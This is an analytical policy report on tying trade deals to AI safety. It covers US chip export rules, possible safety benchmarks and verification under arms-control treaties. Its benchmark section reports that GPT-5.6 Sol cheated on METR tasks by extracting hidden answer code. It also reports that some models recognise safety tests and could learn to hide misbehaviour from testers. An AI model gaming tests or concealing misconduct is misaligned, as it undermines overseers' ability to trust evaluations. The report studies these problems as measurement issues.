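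The checks are weaker once the chips arrive. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens customers, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to undisclosed users without permission. Much of the evidence for this comes from the buyer. BIS has promised to check the exporters' certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule contains no schedule of inspections in China.

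Licensing records released by a US House committee in November 2026 show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy reports that New York Times reporters visited the offices of two companies named in the records and found them empty. The committee's chairman called both "fake companies". The Commerce Department replied that it had followed national security regulations and that every Nvidia and AMD allocation had been judged to carry little risk of diversion. If the reports are correct, officials accepted assurances about buyers that a visit could have called into question.

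It is unclear how many chips China received. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Approval alone is therefore weak evidence that either country got what it wanted from the bargain.

### Malaysia's trade agreement and a withdrawn US draft

The US-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in October 2025, is a tariff agreement with a security clause. Article 5.1 applies when the United States restricts imports from another country to protect US economic or national security. Once notified, Malaysia has to adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for doing so. Critics in Malaysia argued that the clause would surrender the country's sovereignty by letting Washington influence its trade with China. The Malaysian government replied that the clause covers only concerns both countries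 share.

The agreement is a useful precedent for combining tariffs and security in one text, but its vague benchmark could cause a dispute. The two governments could easily disagree about whether a Malaysian quota is as restrictive as a US tariff, or whether they share a concern.

Signing it did not exempt Malaysia from new chip controls. In November 2026 BIS named Malaysia among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion and began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both governments could compare these figures with export records.

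The Commerce Department also drafted a general formula for chip deals that would have made large orders depend on investment in the United States, but it withdrew the draft in March 2026. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. Countries that want chips therefore still have to negotiate individual deals. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for them.

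### The chip rule of November 2026

The latest US chip rule is unilateral. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It closes a gap in the earlier controls, which restricted chip shipments to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury Department with writing the rule.

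The main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings.

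Twelve million TPP equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would need more than four years to reach the US figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about five months to reach the European Union's 10²⁵. A Chinese company with computing power below the threshold therefore could not train the very largest models in a reasonable time, but it could still train some models that regulators consider significant.

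Exporters have to do much of the checking. They must obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This reverses the usual burden of proof and discourages data centres from refusing to cooperate. An AI safety agreement could use a similar presumption against a party that denied inspectors access.

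A data centre also needs permission for chips it already has if it begins to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to customers.

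The five countries that need new licences are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it could respond with import restrictions. This would make a country's access to the US market depend on how well it polices AI chips. However, the threat is unilateral, and the affected country would have no agreed benchmark for contesting it.

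### The terms compared

| Arrangement | What is promised | What is measured | Who checks | What the US can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi licences, 2025 | Security and reporting; investment in the UAE's case | Number of chips; no published investment target | US licensing officials | Further licences |
| UAE upgrade, July 2026 | Effective export controls; G42 and Core42 become US companies or reapply | Whether the buyer is on the approved list | BIS, with an officer in the UAE | Renewal for G42 and Core42 after 6 April 2027 |
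| US-Malaysia trade agreement, 2025 | Measures that match US import restrictions | Whether their effect is equivalent | The two governments | Favourable tariff terms |
| H20 and H200 sales to China | A share of revenue; for the H200, also no military use and screening of remote users | Revenue; for the H200, also chip performance and sales volume | For the H200, a US laboratory before export, then BIS | Export licences |
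| Draft on large orders, withdrawn March 2026 | Investment in the United States | Size of the order and the investment | Nobody, since it never took effect | Licences for large orders |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | No large-scale computing power for Chinese companies without a licence | 12 million TPP | Exporters, data centres and BIS | Chips, and possibly access to the US market |

The H200 rule comes closest to a safety commitment, since it requires exporters to confirm that the chips are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. But this condition concerns the buyer's purpose, so a developer with no interest in weapons could meet it and still release a model that helps others build them. The UAE framework mentions efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" without defining what that means. The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model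 weights, which was also a security condition.

BIS could add a safety commitment to its licences without creating a new procedure, since it already makes exports depend on an independent laboratory's certificate. The laboratory would have a harder task, however, because it can compare a chip with a published specification, while BIS has no comparable specification for a safe model.

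## Which AI safety benchmarks could an agreement rely on?

A first agreement could use training compute to decide which models it covers, and required steps such as testing before release to decide whether each party has complied. Scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are better evidence of risk, but they depend too much on the testing method to trigger tariff changes automatically. Safeguard tests and security standards are useful mainly for models that developers keep on their own computers.

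Before tariffs can depend on a benchmark, the parties need a counting rule, so that two officials with the same records arrive at the same number. The other side's experts should get the same result when they repeat the measurement. Nobody should be able to improve the number without reducing the risk. The benchmark should also stay useful for longer than the interval between the agreement's reviews. If the parties revise their tests once a year but every new model gets full marks after six months, they have no working benchmark for the rest of the year. Neither side should have to disclose military or commercial secrets to prove that it complied.

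Some of these requirements conflict. If both governments hold the test questions, either can repeat the test, but either can also train its models on the answers. If one government keeps the questions secret, the test is harder to game, but the other government has to trust the score.

| Candidate | Would both sides get the same result? | How could a party game it? | How long would it stay useful? | Which secrets are at risk? |
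|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, once they agree what to include | Hide a training run or split it up | Years, if they revise the threshold | Data-centre hardware and security |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Only with an identical test set-up | Test under weak settings, or train on the questions | Sometimes only months | Weapons knowledge and ways to get the most out of a model |
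| Safeguard tests | Only for one fixed version of a model | Block only the attacks in the test | Until someone finds new attacks | Methods of attack |
| Security standards | Mostly, with a detailed checklist | Comply on paper | Probably years | Weak points in a developer's defences |
| Process duties | Yes, from dated records | Run an undemanding test | Years | Few, unless inspectors need the full test results |

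### Training compute

Compute is easier to measure than risk because it is a physical quantity, the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the time they run. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control also relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. They see no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system in advance. The risk depends on what the model can do, who uses it and what safeguards are in place, and no instrument measures these.

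The parties would still have to decide what to include in the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's reasoning afterwards. The two stages add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the rule counts both. The parties would also need a rule for operations on shorter numbers, which many chips perform faster. They could borrow the adjustment in the US measure of total processing performance.

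Measuring compute need not reveal much about how a model works. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research and judges that rivals would risk less by working together on verification methods and shared protocols than on tests or infrastructure. Research into how to verify the compute used in a training run, for example, is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's hardware and security systems, and the methods for verifying compute are at an early stage.

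The main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that just meets the threshold today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in three years, so the agreement would exempt models as capable as those it was written to cover. Regularly lowering the threshold would help, but efficiency does not improve on a schedule, and each cut would bring in more developers and more harmless models. Compute can still serve as a first filter, but it would be a poor reason to raise a tariff, since a large training run does no harm in itself.

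### Why one model can get several scores

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer system. Two tests of general ability show how much scores can depend on the way a test is run. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn to play without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

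The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

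Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning the testers let it do. In the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. If an agreement had set a threshold of 50 per cent, Astra would have exceeded it at three of the six effort settings in the standard harness and at all six in the other. Training compute would not have reflected this variation, because the model was the same each time.

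ARC Prize reports both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. For a dangerous capability, the higher score would matter more, since a determined attacker would use the best set-up available. But a government that would lose a tariff cut over a high score would have a reason to prefer the standard harness at low effort. Developers normally have the opposite incentive, because they want their models to do well on tests.

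Even specialists can overlook the set-up. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The technology site TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

Cheating by the model causes a different problem. METR, a US research organization that tests AI models, uses coding tasks to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

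| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a trade consequence began at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule and exceed it under the other two. Negotiators could write one of these rules into the agreement, but that would only make the result predictable. METR's usual rule records a failure when a model gets into hidden files, even though the model may have shown a skill that the agreement should cover. Excluding these attempts removes the data from several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

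As a condition of METR's access to the model, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its report before publication, which a treaty inspector could not accept. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. An agreement would have to guarantee that testers could report to both governments without the developer's consent.

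### How chance affects a pass mark

Even a well-designed test can produce the wrong result by chance. Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and the agreement allows at most 20 per cent of them to succeed. The model's true rate, the share that would succeed over an unlimited number of similar attempts, is 18 per cent, so it complies. On average, 36 of the 200 attempts would succeed, but just five more successes by chance would bring the total to 41 and put the model in breach.

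The number of successes varies from one set of tasks to the next. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is √(200 × 0.18 × 0.82), or about 5.4. The limit of 40 is only four successes above the average, so a breach by bad luck is quite likely. The chance is about 20 per cent by exact calculation, or about 23 per cent by the usual bell-curve approximation.

With 2,000 tasks the average is 360 successes and the limit is 400. The gap between them is ten times as large, but the standard deviation has grown only to about 17, so the chance of a false breach falls to about 1 per cent.

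Small tests also miss real breaches. A model with a true rate of 22 per cent would pass the 200-task test more than a quarter of the time. The parties could allow a margin and impose the trade consequence only when the measured rate is above 25 per cent. A model with a true rate of 18 per cent would then very rarely be wrongly found in breach, but one with a true rate of 22 per cent would pass nearly nine times out of ten.

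The problem grows with the number of models. If a country released ten models, each with a true rate of 18 per cent, the chance that at least one would fail the 200-task test would be almost 90 per cent. Under a rule that withdrew a tariff cut after any failure, the country would probably lose the cut even though all its models complied. Testing each model on 2,000 tasks would reduce the chance of at least one failure to about 10 per cent.

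These figures assume that the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Real test tasks are often variations of one another. If the 2,000 tasks were ten versions each of 200 basic tasks, and a model always gave the same result on all ten versions, the larger test would be no more precise than the smaller one. An agreement would need to specify how varied the tasks must be as well as how many.

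### Tests that expire and models that recognize them

A test can become too easy for new models within months. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and OpenAI's model Astra came close to a perfect score in September. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, scored 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench. Another hacking test, ExploitGym, is still hard for Astra, which scored 42.4 per cent.

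A test on which models already get full marks can still trigger an obligation, because a model with full marks for hacking plainly needs strong protections. However, the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. An agreement that named particular tests would probably be out of date before its first annual review. The parties could instead let a technical body replace the tests, but each government would then be letting that body change the conditions attached to its tariffs.

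Some models can also recognize when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found early signs of it in Chinese models, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the US model Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent on the same measure, the highest of any model in the study. This score makes a pass on a safety test less convincing, because testers can no longer assume that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. It does not prove that Claude cheated, since a model can recognize a test and still behave normally.

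GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about its test environment, according to METR. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A tariff cut for low rates of detected misbehaviour could therefore reward developers whose models had become better at hiding it.

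### How US and Chinese tests compare

US and Chinese researchers test for many of the same extreme risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, covers seven: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The lab uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits a model must not cross. If a model crosses a red line, its development, deployment or both should stop. Western companies' safety frameworks have a similar structure. They typically include risk thresholds, protective measures and commitments to pause, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

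The definitions agree most closely on self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update from the Shanghai laboratory, defines it as a model deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Google's 2024 framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), describes a model that acquires resources by itself and uses them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself". A model that copied itself to a computer supplied by the testers could meet the Shanghai definition but not Google's, because it had not acquired the computer. Negotiators could settle this difference by adding one sentence on whether the model must acquire the computer itself.

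Tests of hacking ability are also similar. Liu and colleagues use "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. These come from CyBench, a public test from researchers at Stanford University. The laboratory also runs more realistic attacks in 32 simulated environments. Like Google, it distinguishes between a model that helps a human attacker and one that carries out a whole attack alone.

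Among the risk categories that share a label, AI research is the one where the meanings differ most. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Unmitigated?*, covers a model that could fully automate the development of other dangerous models. Under "uncontrolled AI R&D", Liu and colleagues test whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and whether AI agents pick up unsafe habits as they build up memories and tools. A model that could automate this development but showed neither problem would reach Amazon's threshold and pass the Shanghai tests. If the two governments agreed only to test for "AI R&D risk", each could claim to comply while measuring something different.

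Some evidence suggests that the two countries' tests give similar results. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai laboratory's findings resembled his company's. One executive's remark is weaker evidence than a published comparison, and Singer describes tests in both countries as nascent and largely unstandardized. Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on eight Chinese and five US models, which shows that one country's researchers can examine at least the public versions of the other's models without a treaty.

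China has no single official test that negotiators could adopt. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its test suite in February 2026. However, its tests for the first half of the year covered only some of these new risks, and it has published results without naming the models, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. An anonymous result cannot justify a tariff, because the other government would not know which model had failed. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of tests, from research institutes in Beijing. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory as the most promising Chinese partners for the British and US safety institutes.

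Zhou Bowen would be a natural contact for such work. He directs the Shanghai laboratory and chairs the AI safety group at TC260, China's main standards body for the field, where he has called for exploring international recognition of test results. He also sits with US researchers on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Members take part as individuals, so their agreement commits neither government.

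Secrecy would limit how far the two governments could align their tests. Singer argues that neither should explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data or share specialist biological knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues add that techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities in tests can also improve the model in ordinary use. They see less risk in jointly testing for false or biased content, but limiting joint tests to such content would leave out the dangers that most concern the two governments. A workable compromise would be to agree on definitions, reporting rules and minimum effort settings while each government keeps its most sensitive test questions secret.

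### Safeguards and security

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections block harmful requests. It matters for models that already have dangerous abilities, because the protections are meant to keep users from reaching them. A result applies only to the version tested. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become broadly dishonest after further training in which as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the data was flawed. An inspector would therefore have to retest a model after each significant update.

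The tests are much less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the safeguards through further training, and even harmless further training can weaken them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, helped to write the framework. Because developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, the framework calls for stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release.

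This could make a safeguard benchmark affect the United States and China unequally. Six of the eight Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were open, compared with one of the five US models. The sample is too small to represent either industry, but it suggests the two countries would probably disagree about how to test open models. If the parties tested models as released, Chinese developers could score well on safeguards that a user could soon remove. If they tested open models with the safeguards removed, China could object that the rule penalized its developers for sharing their work.

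Security standards have a similar limit. They cover measures against the theft of a model's weights, so they are pointless for a developer that publishes its weights. For closed models, a detailed checklist could give consistent results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common frameworks for protecting weights without revealing the weights or each company's specific defences, much as countries have agreed on encryption standards. Checking compliance is more delicate, because a foreign inspector who confirms that a laboratory's defences work may also learn where they are weak. Certification by a third party that both governments trust would reduce this problem.

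### Process duties

A process duty requires a developer to carry out a step, such as testing a model before release or reporting a serious incident. Officials can usually check compliance from dates and records, without agreeing on how dangerous the model is. Such a duty also outlasts any particular test, since a developer can meet it with newer tests.

Many companies already have procedures that an agreement could build on. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including the Emirati company G42. In China, 13 companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

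The policies are only partly comparable because each company largely chooses its own limits. Even the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to establish "clear and measurable thresholds" without setting the values, as the excerpt in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) shows. If an agreement required only that each developer have a policy and follow it, developers with lax limits could comply most easily.

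If the agreement only required testing, a developer could also comply by using an easy test, so the agreement should set minimum conditions. It could require testers to use the exact version to be released, try the developer's own harness at high effort, report how they treated cheating, and give both governments the results. These conditions would rule out the easiest ways to produce a misleadingly low score, though they would not guarantee an accurate one. A missing report would be a clear breach, while a worrying score could lead to consultations or further tests before it affected trade.

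For incident reporting, the trade consequence should depend on whether a government reported each known incident on time. A country would keep its tariff cut if a developer promptly disclosed an accident, but could lose it if a concealed accident later came to light. The number of reports would be a bad benchmark, because a country could improve its figure by concealing incidents, and a country with honest developers might look worse than one with secretive developers. Bucknall and colleagues recommend the kind of common definition of an incident that the US-China incident channel still lacks.

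## How did arms control treaties check compliance?

Under the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, each government declared what it had, and the other checked the declaration with satellites, inspectors and instruments that both had approved. Negotiators kept the checks narrow, so that an inspector could recognize a banned missile without learning much about the permitted ones. This method would suit AI chips and data centres fairly well, because inspectors can count and locate them, but it would be less suitable for AI models, because inspectors can't see from outside what a model can do.

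### Trying out the instruments first

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) note that the treaty drew attention to methods of estimating the size of an explosion. Scientists abroad had to rely on seismic waves, whose strength depends on the rock they pass through as well as on the bomb. A formula based on US tests in Nevada could make a lawful Soviet test appear to exceed the limit.

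In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The visitors measured the shock wave close to each explosion, which gave them an estimate of its size to compare with seismic estimates. Seismic recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres put the Soviet explosion at about 120 kilotons. The two governments later agreed on new verification rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after they had signed it.

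Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where rivals made arms control easier by working together on verification. The United States and China could similarly test the same AI model separately and compare scores. But dangerous capability has no fixed physical unit like the kiloton, so it would be harder for them than for the nuclear scientists to work out which measurement was wrong.

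### Declarations and inspections under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in June 1988, banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was the first arms control treaty between the two countries with intrusive verification. The ban covered missiles and launchers, which inspectors could count, but each country could reuse the warheads on other weapons.

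The first step was an exchange of data. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* covers the missiles, launchers and support equipment each side had on 1 November 1987. In an updated version, the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments also supplied weights and site diagrams that marked the areas open to inspectors.

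Teams of ten then visited the listed sites and had 24 hours at each to confirm the numbers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*. They recorded 7,681 items, the Federation reports, close to the 7,771 in the two updated declarations. They also checked the stated dimensions and weights, because later inspectors would use these to identify missiles. The lists made cheating riskier too, because a banned missile found at an undeclared site would have been hard to explain as an oversight.

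Inspectors also monitored the destruction of missiles and the closing of sites, and made short-notice visits. In all, the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540, according to International Information Programs. A photograph in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows that the heads of the US and Soviet teams signed the same inspection report when the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles in May 1991. A joint report would be valuable in a trade agreement, because officials could not easily withdraw a tariff cut if the two sides' accounts conflicted.

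Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were based outside the United States and the Soviet Union. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that the host countries had to consent to inspections even though they were not parties to the treaty. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a US or Chinese developer trained its models in a third country.

### How inspectors told an SS-20 from an SS-25

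The Soviet Union had to give up the SS-20 but could keep building the SS-25, a longer-range missile. It had assembled both at a plant in Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The most useful difference for telling them apart was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

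The treaty kept US inspectors outside the plant because inside they could have learned how the Soviet Union built some of its most modern missiles. Up to 30 inspectors could live at the site, watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter for up to 13 years. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

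Eight random checks are enough to deter large-scale cheating but not to catch every violation. Suppose 80 canisters left the plant in a year and the scanner could not tell the missiles apart. Inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, but a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. Those odds may be good enough if one extra missile makes little military difference. One undeclared AI model could matter much more, so inspectors would need to randomly check a larger share of training runs.

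In March 1990 the two sides disagreed over whether CargoScan, the large US X-ray machine at the plant gate, was ready for use, and a missile left during the dispute. Lifflander (2015) calls this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

Soviet inspectors had equivalent rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned US missile. The United States was not assembling a similar missile there, so the main purpose was reciprocity. Both countries would lose the right to monitor the gates if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones.

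Soviet missile bases posed the same problem, because a canister labelled as an SS-25 might hold an SS-20. US negotiators pointed out that the SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Inspectors could therefore measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister and compare the pattern with reference measurements from the summer of 1989, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, this was the treaty's only verification provision for the nuclear components.

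Neutron detectors are a promising precedent for AI because they let inspectors check one agreed fact without seeing the warhead. A similar instrument for AI might reveal only whether a training run had exceeded a compute threshold.

### START and New START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its 2010 successor, New START, limited long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them, so negotiators had to decide how to count them. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads mounted on each deployed missile, but it counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry. A bomber with eight nuclear weapons would therefore use only one of the 1,550 deployed warheads each country could have. This rule understated the real number, but it meant inspectors did not have to track bombs in and out of storage.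 An AI agreement could use a simple formula for training compute and accept a similar loss of accuracy.

Under New START, the United States and Russia notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed covered weapons. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep covered during the count. If the count did not match the declaration for that missile, the inspectors had evidence of a false report.

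The inspected country also needed to know that the visitors' equipment was not a spying device. Under START, the inspecting side had to deliver one of each item for purchase or examination before first use, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission specified the radiation detector's design and its counting time of about 150 seconds. When US engineers replaced the ageing equipment for New START, Russian experts examined the new version for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Inspectors now used the detectors for a different purpose, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. Negotiators could similarly agree on a fixed version of the software for testing AI models, which both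 governments would examine before use.

New START ended for political reasons, although its verification methods had worked for years. In 2021 the two governments extended it unconditionally until February 2026. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on new talks about weapons outside the treaty, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. It could still count missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

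The treaty expired in February 2026, and no successor is known. The three-power declaration on nuclear risks of November 2026 does not replace the treaty's inspections. The suspension shows that an unrelated dispute can end inspections even if neither side has exceeded a limit, which is a risk for any agreement that links AI to trade.

### Joint inspectors and private companies

Argentina and Brazil had both run nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards. In 1991 they set up a permanent inspection body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also inspects both countries under a separate four-party agreement, which gives outsiders an independent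 check that the two neighbours are not covering for each other.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Argentina and Brazil, suggests that a two-country agreement can have its own staff and procedures without a worldwide treaty. But neither country had nuclear weapons to hide, and relations had improved after both returned to civilian rule. Even so, Brazil later hid parts of its uranium centrifuges behind panels during IAEA inspections to protect the design. The United States and China have many more secrets in their AI laboratories and trust each other less, so an agency staffed only by those two countries would probably need a third party to settle disputes.

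The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the better precedent for inspecting private companies. Chemical weapons have a limited military role, but civilian companies use many of the same chemicals. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations to protect their trade secrets.

Negotiators responded with a procedure called managed access. During a challenge inspection, which a member can request if it suspects another of cheating, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons. An AI company could use the same procedure to hide customer data or unrelated research, but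 it could not simply hide the model, because inspectors would need to test it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, although inspectors routinely visited declared chemical plants. The right to demand an inspection may still deter cheating, but governments seem reluctant to make a formal accusation. An AI agreement would probably work better with routine inspections that no government has to justify.

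### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections as intrusive as those of the INF Treaty are unusual. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn enough to help their own side win a war or an arms race.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other rewards it for not doing so. If the other state detects cheating, the deal ends. Inspections must make detection likely enough that the first state does not expect to gain from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a month of secret arming costs 0.1 units and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a weapon. Having the weapon is worth 60 units more to the cheater than being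 punished. The expected gain from a month of cheating is 0.01 × 60 − 0.1, or 0.5 units.

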